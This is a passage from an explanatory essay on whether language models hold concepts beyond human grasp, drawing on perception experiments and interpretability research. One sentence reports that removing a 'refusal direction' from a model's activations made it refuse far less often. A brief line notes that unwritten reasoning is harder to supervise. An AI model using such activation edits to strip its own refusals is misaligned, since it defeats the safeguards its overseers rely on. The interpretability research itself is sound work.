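In 1688 William Molyneux, whose wife was blind, asked Locke whether a person born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them on first seeing them. Such a person already has the concept of a cube and can describe and use it, so Molyneux was asking whether this is enough to recognise a cube by sight.

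Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested this in India, in a study published in 2011. Their five patients, aged 8 to 17, had been blind from birth, four with cataracts and one with damaged corneas. Before surgery, the patients could tell light from dark but could not make out shapes. Within two days of the operation, the researchers gave them simple blocks from a children's toy set and asked them to pick a matching block from a pair.

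They were right 98 per cent of the time when they felt the first block and then chose by touch, and 92 per cent of the time when they saw it and then chose by sight. But when they had to choose by sight the block they had just felt, they were right 58 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent they would have got by guessing.

Held and colleagues later retested three of the patients with new blocks, one after five days, one after a week and one after nearly five months. None had received special training, but about 80 per cent of the time they could now recognise by sight a block they had felt, according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*.

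Schwenkler (2012) objected that the first failure might have been purely visual. A patient can match two views of the same block just by noticing a similar flat pattern. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* notes that even counting lines might be enough. But matching by sight and touch requires the patient to see the block as a solid object whose shape stays the same from any angle, which newly sighted people may not yet be able to do. If Schwenkler is right, the experiment doesn't show that the patients' concept of shape was tied to touch.

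*Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result from two boys in Ethiopia, aged 11 and 13, born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each boy chose by sight the shape he was touching in nine trials out of ten. Someone guessing would do that well about once in 93 attempts. A third boy, born with a cataract in only one eye, got six out of ten, which could easily be luck. The two boys could match solid shapes even though they lacked the depth perception that comes from using both eyes together.

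These boys had a few more days to look around than Held's patients had before their first test, so the two studies are compatible. Within a week, some patients gained whatever they had lacked at first, so this was not the permanent limit that Step 1 requires. But they needed working eyes to gain it, and nobody can give people an organ that shows them a fourth dimension.

### A belt that points north

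Some animals can sense the Earth's magnetic field, but researchers have found no reliable sign that people can. The feelSpace belt gives people the same information through touch. It has 30 small vibrating units around the waist, and the one facing north switches on, so the vibration moves around the body as the wearer turns.

In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, König, Schumann and colleagues (2016) had nine people spend all their waking hours for seven weeks wearing a belt that vibrates on the side facing magnetic north. A control group of five practised finding their way outdoors over the same period without the belt. Eight of the nine wearers reported a new sense of spatial perception, and one said in the sixth week, "Space is getting wider and deeper." Another realised they had been using the signal without being aware of it. The wearers did not come to feel magnetism. The control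 group's ratings of their own spatial perception did not rise in the same way.

König and colleagues led the belt wearers along winding paths and asked them to walk straight back to the start. The belt did not significantly improve their accuracy. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a real benefit, and the paths may have been short enough for people to find their way back using their sense of balance and movement.

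*Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (Schmidt, König and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger study, with 27 wearers and 26 controls. The wearers trained with the belt for six weeks, and then both groups explored a virtual town for two and a half hours. When pointing to buildings out of sight, the wearers had a median error about 10 degrees smaller than the controls'. They also found their way to buildings about 44 seconds faster. Both effects were statistically small. The wearers were far better at pointing north with the belt switched off, but that comparison means little because nobody had told the controls which way north was.

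The wearers kept the belt on during the other tasks, so they may have done better simply because they had a compass. Unlike the controls, they had also trained for six weeks, and might have learned to pay more attention to directions in general. Either way, the belt probably helped them use a concept they already had, since they could all describe north beforehand. Their reports of a wider, deeper space suggest that some of them had also begun to picture their surroundings differently, but the pointing scores cannot confirm this.

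### A colour outside the normal range

People see colour with three kinds of cell in the retina, called L, M and S cones because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. Their ranges overlap, and any light that excites an M cone also excites nearby L or S cones. The brain therefore never receives a signal from M cones alone in ordinary life.

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to produce that signal with a laser. They mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each volunteer's retina and identified each one's type. Then they tracked the eye's movements and fired about 100,000 tiny pulses of light a second at chosen cones. They estimated that only a third of the light the cones caught went to the intended cells, so the signal was far from pure. The volunteers still saw a small square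 of very intense blue-green, which Fong and colleagues named "olo".

Five volunteers, three of them co-authors, made 222 colour matches in all. To test whether olo was outside the normal range, they compared it with light of a single wavelength, which gives the most intense blue-green that people can normally see. They could match the two only by adding white to olo, which means that olo equals that blue-green minus some white. No ordinary light can contain less than no white, so olo must lie beyond the normal range. When Fong and colleagues aimed the pulses two cones away from their targets, the volunteers saw only the ordinary colour of the laser.

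Ren Ng, one of the researchers, had expected the colour to be the "greenest green you never saw", but told PsyPost that its blue-green hue surprised him. This is about as close as anyone has come to reproducing Jackson's story. Before anyone had seen olo, the team could describe it precisely, as a signal of zero from the L cones, one from the M cones and zero from the S cones, and could use that description to build a machine that produced something near it. But they couldn't picture it correctly. Ng's surprise doesn't settle whether Jackson was right, because Mary knew every physical fact about vision and Ng did not. A better theory of how the brain handles signals from the cones might have predicted the hue.

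Olo is a new colour, but it doesn't add a new dimension to colour vision. Three numbers, one for each kind of cone, are enough to specify it, as they are for every other colour a person with normal vision sees. A fourth kind of cone would add a dimension. Fong and colleagues mention an experiment in which gene therapy gave adult squirrel monkeys a third kind of cone, and the monkeys then behaved as if they saw colour in three dimensions instead of two. Fong and colleagues suggest using their lasers to imitate a fourth kind of cone in people, who, unlike the monkeys, could describe what the new dimension looked like.

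## What high-dimensional representation inside a neural network amounts to

Human colour vision needs only three numbers for each colour, while a language model uses thousands for a single word. The second step of the argument from Flatland is to treat those thousands of numbers as a sign that machines work natively in many dimensions. Researchers have worked out what some of the numbers do.

### From a word to a direction

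A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Skuse gives the usual length as 512 to 4,096 numbers, and OpenAI used 12,288 in GPT-3, its 2020 model. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. At first the list for "bank" reflects little more than the word itself. Later layers bring in information from the surrounding text, so the lists for a river bank and a savings bank become more different. The model uses the final list to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine what it writes next.

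If we treat the list as an arrow, a feature can be a direction. The further the arrow extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. To measure this, we multiply the arrow's list by the direction's list, entry by entry, and add up the results. If the direction for "about food" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), an activation of (3, 4, 1) gives 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5, so the text is probably about food. An activation of (4, −3, 1) gives 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, even though this arrow is just as long as the first.

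Directions can affect what a model does. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which Andy Arditi and others found a direction associated with refusing requests. The model refused much less often when they removed this direction from its activations, and more often when they added it.

### Room for more features than dimensions

Two features don't interfere with each other if their directions are at right angles, because an arrow along one gives a reading of zero for the other. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all exactly at right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

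The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. We can find its typical size by considering two random arrows of length 1 in d dimensions. If we turn the axes so that the first arrow lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the second arrow. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of that arrow's d entries add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine averages zero, so its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically is from zero, is 1/√d.

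| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Random pairs within 5° of a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 61% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | over 99.999% |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | over 99.999% |

Suppose we allow cosines between −0.1 and 0.1, which means angles between about 84 and 96 degrees. In 12,288 dimensions, the chance that the angle between two random directions falls outside this range is at most 2e^(−61.4). A collection of N random directions contains about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs outside the range stays below one until N reaches e^(30.7), or about 20 trillion. Some collection of roughly that size must therefore have no pairs outside the range.

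In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small networks take advantage of this to store more features than they have dimensions. The networks let the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a network that treats negative readings as zero recovers the right answer. If the first two are active together, their readings are only 0.5 each, so the scheme works well only when features are rarely active at the same time.

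Large networks can have more features active at once before interference obscures the signal. If 100 features are active in 12,288 dimensions and their directions are random, their combined interference with the reading of any other feature is typically √(100/12,288), or about 0.09, compared with a signal of 1. In three dimensions it would be about 5.8, much larger than the signal.

This geometry is unintuitive to people used to three dimensions, where most pairs of directions are far from perpendicular. Yet a few lines of algebra prove it, and engineers rely on it without being able to picture it. Superposition is also an ordinary reason why activations are hard to read. Each number in the list contributes to many features at once, so the list can look meaningless even if every feature it represents is familiar.

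### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

The best-understood example of a network's own method comes from arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on an imaginary clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The network quickly memorised those and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the others right, so it must have found a method.

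The method treats addition as rotation:

1. Turn each number into an angle. On a clock with 113 hours, each hour is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 20 becomes 63.7.
2. Add the angles. The total is 382.3 degrees, which is one full turn and 22.3 degrees.
3. Find the hour at that angle, which is 7.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines these using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Nobody had given it these identities. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method with the more obvious one of laying numbers end to end along a line, as on a slide rule.

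A single circle would barely distinguish neighbouring answers, because 7 and 8 are only 3.19 degrees apart and the cosine of that angle is 0.998, almost as high as the 1 for an exact match. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the angle between neighbours is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. It scores each possible answer by adding up the five cosines. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2.

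When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but it did slightly better than before when they deleted all the others. The network's lists had 128 numbers, but the answer depended almost entirely on ten quantities, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles, which anyone can draw on paper.

Networks also learned multiplication on the same kind of clock, but their activity looked much less readable. It seemed to involve every frequency at once, and researchers suspected a fundamentally different method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the confusion to a mathematical tool designed for addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, researchers can see that the network converts multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, the successive powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is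 3⁴, adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁷. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ is the same as 3¹, which is 3. In ordinary arithmetic, 6 × 4 = 24, which is three full turns of the clock plus 3 hours. Number theorists have used such exponents since Carl Friedrich Gauss, two centuries ago.

This mechanism would have seemed unreadable to people until somebody tried the right tool. That is an encouraging precedent, but the case was easy because people chose the task and already knew the mathematics. Understanding one network also doesn't guarantee understanding the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the training settings could lead networks to a different mechanism for the same sums.

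### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for similar structures in models trained on ordinary text. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then grouped similar directions and looked at the shapes the groups formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months.

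A point on a circle has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. One alone usually doesn't identify the point, but it restricts what the other can be. Engels and colleagues call a feature with this structure irreducible, meaning that it can't be split into two independent features or into two that never occur together.

Engels and colleagues also asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama 143. When they moved an activation to another day's place on the circle, the model's answer shifted towards the correct one for that day. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of the weekday questions correctly, so having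 a circular representation doesn't mean that a model can use it.

The small network added hours by turning the circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that one of the larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, doesn't add days this way. Asked for the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, as many people would.

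To show this, Feucht and colleagues copied activity from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14. Occasionally it answered 114, perhaps because sums of months are never large enough to need a hundreds digit. In one layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total, do most of the adding. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy at ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86. The 28 neurons do use circles, but these have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions, which suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

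Even the circle of weekdays is less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the model represented time passing continuously from one day to the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts for times of day in Llama-3.1-8B. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large.

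Gupta and colleagues then pushed the activation halfway round to the next day in sentences where the model had to predict an hour. The prediction changed by about a minute at most, whereas a push of the same size in a direction that did track time of day changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence expressed uncertainty by placing a flight "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days, rather than falling between them, and moved towards the centre.

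The model therefore seems to represent the days of the week as seven separate states, and researchers added the smooth curve that joins them. This shows that a picture of a machine concept can be easy to grasp but partly wrong.

### A long list is not a view of a large space

A colour photograph of a dog, 64 pixels wide and 64 high, is a list of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, because each pixel needs a number for red, one for green and one for blue. The photograph is therefore a point in a 12,288-dimensional space, just as an activation in GPT-3 is. People who look at it see a small, blurry picture of a dog and do not perceive 12,288 dimensions of space.

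The signals that travel from the viewer's eyes to the brain when they look at the picture form an even longer list, since each optic nerve has about a million fibres. Psychologists likewise use many dimensions to describe how people judge similarity, without supposing that anyone sees those dimensions.

The Flatland argument treats these representational dimensions as if they were directions of space, like the one the Sphere can move in but the Square cannot. An ordinary home computer can rotate a four-dimensional cube by applying simple rules to four numbers for each corner, so reasoning about extra directions of space does not take thousands of numbers.

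Unlike a photograph, a model computes with the geometry of its lists. Models measure how closely arrows point in the same direction, and much of their ability depends on this. But the angles stand for things like relevance and similarity of meaning, and rarely for directions in which anything could move. Brains appear to do something similar. In the usual simplified account, a neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection and adds up the results, which is the same calculation as reading a feature from an activation. A neuron with 10,000 inputs does this in 10,000 dimensions, but that doesn't help the person whose neuron it is understand 10,000-dimensional space.

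To find out how well machines handle four-dimensional space, researchers would have to compare models with trained people on spatial tasks, such as the mazes that Aflalo and Graziano used. A model that received the maze as text could keep track of four numbers and calculate the way back, the same shortcut that made it hard to say what the human players had learned. In a fairer test, the model and the people would get the same images, work with shapes that were new to them, and write nothing down. If the model won, that would show it was more skilled at using four-dimensional geometry, but not whether people could come to understand what it did.

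### How much of the activity words can convey

If many of a model's distinctions had no human equivalent, a description of its activity in ordinary language should leave a lot out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two copies of a model together. One copy receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry as much information about the activation as possible.

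A reconstruction that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The copies scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after practising on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after full training. Most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a secret code the copies could have developed that only looked like English, because paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly.

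The descriptions capture themes better than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. They are still somewhat connected to what the model does. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet about a carrot, the description of its activity mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned the edited text back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

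The missing 20 to 40 per cent might contain distinctions we have no words for, but it might equally contain noise or details that don't fit into a few paragraphs. The scores were also still rising slowly as training went on. The 60 to 80 per cent doesn't measure human understanding, because the reader in the experiment was a copy of the model. The score also reflects how large a pattern is, regardless of how much it matters.

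Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that size and importance can differ greatly. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in which a small push to the model's activity makes it more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged this over a thousand texts to find the directions that generally prepare a model to use a word. They used these directions to read Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity. In one test, they told it to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The readings showed "nine" in the later layers and then "seven", although the model wrote neither.

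About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activity. Yet they largely determine what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then replaced part of its representation with the corresponding part for another item. The new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they replaced the part made up of word directions, but in only 5 per cent when they replaced the much larger remainder. When they suppressed the strongest word directions, the model still wrote fluently and could tell positive reviews from negative ones, but its accuracy on questions needing two steps of reasoning fell, reaching nearly zero under the strongest suppression.

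More than 90 per cent of the activity thus lies outside the part that prepares the model to produce words. The features Gurnee and colleagues found there mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping, so the amount of activity is little evidence of alien concepts. The model can also put some of this activity into words when asked. When it had to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readings. The word did appear when the model was asked which part of speech came next, and it answered correctly. Similarly, most English speakers say "big red bus" rather than "red big bus" without ever having thought about the rule.

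Gurnee and colleagues took their idea from a theory of the human brain, according to which only a small part of the brain's activity at any moment is available for report. Two of the neuroscientists behind the theory discuss the comparison in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). If the comparison holds, it is normal for minds that use language to leave much of their activity unreported, and this doesn't by itself distinguish machines from people.

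Models can also reason in writing. Suppressing the word directions harmed Claude's answers to mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working. Reasoning that a model doesn't write down is harder to supervise, but it can still involve familiar concepts, as with the unwritten "nine" and "seven".

### Searching with human labels

Most of the features that researchers have named inside language models already had names. This is likely because the usual search starts with a concept people can name. To find a feature for sentiment, for example, a researcher collects cheerful and gloomy sentences, averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction for sentiment, if the model has one. Suppose a model uses 10,000 features, people have names for 1,000 of them, and researchers search for 200 of those. They could find all 200 and report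 complete success without learning anything about the 9,000 that have no names.

Pierucci and colleagues ask where the unfamiliar representations are if the space of possible representations is so vast, and compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about extraterrestrial life. They answer that researchers have mostly looked elsewhere. Even when a search doesn't start from labels, researchers often set aside the results they can't sensibly name.

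The two Anthropic methods have related biases. One method's descriptions start out as imitations of summaries in ordinary prose. The other's word directions each correspond to a single token, so a distinction that no token names has no direction of its own. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses many concepts that take several tokens to express.

This bias weakens the evidence that models think mostly in human concepts, but it is not evidence that they don't. Language models learn from text that people wrote, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, so a large overlap with human concepts would be likely even if the searches were unbiased. The counting argument shows that many distinctions are possible, not that models use them.

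Networks trained on other material may be a better place to look for machine-only concepts. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, in which an array of gas sensors responds to a smell and a network learns to tell the patterns apart. Such a network could come to rely on a distinction between smells that no person has noticed or named. That distinction would be a machine-only concept, though a chemist might well be able to explain it.

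The search by Engels and colleagues is an exception because it didn't start from labels. They scored 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 by how hard each was to split into simpler features. The circles for weekdays, months and years all ranked in the top 30, but the highest was only ninth. Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few other interpretable features of this kind. They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring groups, most such features may need more than two dimensions, or there may not be many to find.

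## Measured similarities and differences between human and machine concepts

Psychologists work out people's concepts from their choices, because nobody can search a person's mind for features as researchers search a neural network. In the odd-one-out task, a volunteer sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) uses a suit, a flamingo and a car as an example. Researchers can give a machine the same task and compare the results.

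The instructions don't mention colour, use or any other property, so volunteers decide for themselves what matters. The third object affects that decision. As *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains, people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food. If it is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead.

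### From choices to coordinates

To analyse the choices, a program gives each object a list of coordinates, one for each dimension. No coordinate can be negative, so each one measures how much of some property the object has. To find the similarity of two objects, the program multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which is also how researchers read a feature from an activation. For objects i, j and k, the predicted probability that a person pairs i with j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

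exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

where s is the similarity of a pair and exp(s) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Here are some invented coordinates with only two dimensions:

| Object | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 2 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, and the table has a similarity of 0 with both. The probability that people pair the tomato with the milk should therefore be 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or 79 per cent. If wine replaces the table, the tomato and the milk still have a similarity of 2, but the milk and the wine have a similarity of 2.5, and the tomato and the wine have a similarity of 1. The probability of pairing the tomato with the milk falls to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 12.18), or 33 per cent, and the tomato becomes the most likely odd one out.

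In practice, the program works out the coordinates from people's choices. It starts with random numbers on 100 dimensions and adjusts them to make those choices more probable. A penalty pushes most coordinates towards zero, and the program drops any dimension on which every object scores close to zero. Researchers then name the remaining dimensions by looking at the objects that score highest on each.

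### Dozens of dimensions

Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people about sets of three drawn from 1,854 everyday objects. The choices cover only 0.44 per cent of the 1.06 billion possible sets, but similar objects tend to produce similar choices, so a small sample reveals much about the rest. The analysis yielded 66 dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists them, including food-related, red, tubular and "repetitive or spiky".

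The number depends on the data and the method. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used a different procedure and got 68 in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, while *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses 45. Either way, people compare ordinary objects along dozens of dimensions, and psychologists needed millions of answers to identify them.

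Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* that 7 to 13 dimensions per object were enough to predict people's choices almost as well as all 66. Halford's limit of four variables doesn't apply here, because people can compare objects without deliberately relating the dimensions to one another.

### The same choices put to machines

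Du and colleagues gave the same 4.7 million sets to two older models, using short descriptions of the objects for GPT-3.5 and photographs for Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions, but Du and colleagues kept 66 for each model to match the human figure, so the equal numbers are not a finding.

Experts could give a clear single label to most of the machines' dimensions (60 of GPT-3.5's and 57 of Gemini's) and to 62 of the human ones. The other four human dimensions were hard to label even though they underlie people's own choices, so a machine's dimension is not necessarily foreign to people just because they struggle to name it.

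Both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology, as people do. They also had some that the human analysis lacked, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. People have these concepts too, but Du and colleagues suggest that they group such things under broader headings. People had dimensions for red and black that the models lacked. GPT-3.5 may have lacked them because it received descriptions of the objects instead of images, but Gemini received colour images and still had no dimension for red.

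Human and machine dimensions with the same name matched less closely than the names imply. Du and colleagues counted a machine dimension as strongly related to a human one if their correlation was above 0.4, and 42 of Gemini's dimensions and 31 of GPT-3.5's met this threshold. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation.

Mahner and colleagues studied a different kind of machine, an image-recognition network from 2014 called VGG-16. They used the activations from a layer of 4,096 numbers to simulate 20 million odd-one-out choices. Seventy dimensions, about as many as people use, accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in how similar the network's activations were for different images.

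Most human dimensions concerned what a thing is or what it is for, while the network relied more on how things look. The overall patterns of similarity for humans and the network had a correlation of 0.55.

One of the network's dimensions looked like "animal". Heat maps of the parts of a photograph that mattered most, and artificial images designed to score highly, generally seemed to confirm such labels. But when Mahner and colleagues compared this dimension directly with the human one, they found that some animals scored very low on the network's dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. The dimension overlaps with "animal" but has no everyday name. It might be something like "animals and the textures that often surround them", but that is a guess.

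The network and the people often made the same choice for different reasons, so agreement in behaviour is weak evidence of a shared concept. In the two studies, people relied more on meaning than the image network did, and more on appearance than the language models did. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) similarly found that representations learned from text predicted people's choices fairly well but diverged from them on visual dimensions.

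Training seems to explain part of this. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared networks that had the same design, training images and random starting values. Some learned to predict category labels, and others learned from a language model's representations. The second group matched human similarity judgements better.

### Words for smells and movements

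In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) rated about 4,442 words. They tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

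| Kind of rating | Example | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | How exciting or calming is "flower"? | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience a flower by smelling? | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | How much do you experience a flower by moving your torso? | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

All the successes in the sensory and motor rows are GPT-4's. It was trained on images as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest for ratings closely connected with vision. The strength of that connection accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the advantage. The two models also differed in other ways, so the images may not explain all of the advantage. Xu and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern when they compared Gemini, also trained on images, with the text-only PaLM.

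Text carries some sensory information, as blind people's knowledge of colour also shows. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar various sensations are. The answers reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral on which musical notes an octave apart lie close together. A model can therefore capture how sensations relate to one another even if it poorly predicts how much people experience a flower through smell.

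The gap may also be fairly easy to reduce. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which extra training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. But a similar gap remains in newer models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, using 21 models, and found a large and consistent difference in how people and models connect these concepts with experience.

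The instructions to the models make these results harder to interpret. In the example that Xu and colleagues print, the model has to say how arousing "human beings think each word is". A model could answer well by knowing a lot about people, just as an anthropologist can predict what villagers will call sacred without sharing their religion. High scores on such questions therefore don't show that a model organises its own processing the way people do.

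### Robins, penguins and compact categories

People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for this kind of structure inside more than 40 language models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They grouped the models' representations by similarity and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning identical groups. The average score was about 0.55 when they used the best layer of each model. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

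The models did much worse on typicality. If a model represents robins as more typical birds than penguins, its representation of "robin" should be closer to "bird" than its representation of "penguin" is. For most models, this closeness had a correlation below 0.2 with people's typicality ratings.

Shani and colleagues conclude that the models compress information aggressively while people preserve nuance. They score a set of categories by adding the number of bits needed to say which category an item belongs to and a measure of how widely the items in each category are spread out, so a lower score is better. For example, putting eight items into two equal groups takes one bit per item, plus whatever spread remains within the groups, while giving each item its own group takes three bits per item but leaves no spread. The groups taken from the models had lower scores than the human categories.

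This comparison favours the machines. The score measures each group's spread as distance in a space of representations, and the method that formed the machine groups tries to minimise that spread. Human categories serve other purposes, so they would probably score worse than the machine groups even if the model's concepts were very human. The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it depends on treating the distance between two words as the model's judgement. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internal representations, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

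### Training machines to see similarities as people do

Some differences are easy to change. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, describe a vision model that placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. They adjusted one model to imitate human odd-one-out choices, had it judge many new photographs, and trained other models on its judgements. Afterwards the lizards were closer to other animals.

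The training helped most when the three pictures showed very different kinds of thing. The untrained models agreed with the majority human answer 36 to 57 per cent of the time, and the trained ones 66 to 69 per cent. Individual people agreed with each other 62 per cent of the time, which the trained models could exceed because a majority answer is less affected by individual quirks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, did about as well as the better untrained vision models.

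The trained models were also better at ordinary tasks. When they learned from a single example of each category, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. This suggests that human concepts contain useful information that the models had lacked, although the tasks favoured human concepts because people had defined the categories.

This kind of training moves a machine towards human concepts without explaining the ones it had before, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand the machine. If the untrained model grouped lizards with fruit because of a useful regularity that people had overlooked, Muttenthaler and colleagues may have removed that grouping by training the model.

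### Agreement between machines

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent things more and more alike as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. In their view, this happens because the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality.

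Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the test in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), using 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. They measured similarity in two ways. A global measure compares the whole arrangement of the pictures in the vision model with that of the captions in the language model. A local measure counts how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours have captions among the ten nearest neighbours of its own caption.

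Larger networks can get higher scores on such tests without being more alike. Longer activations raise the global scores even if the two sets of numbers are unrelated. The local measure is much less affected by length. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, chance agreement is 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, however long the activations are. Deeper networks also offer more chances of a lucky match, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, the reported score is the highest of 768 comparisons.

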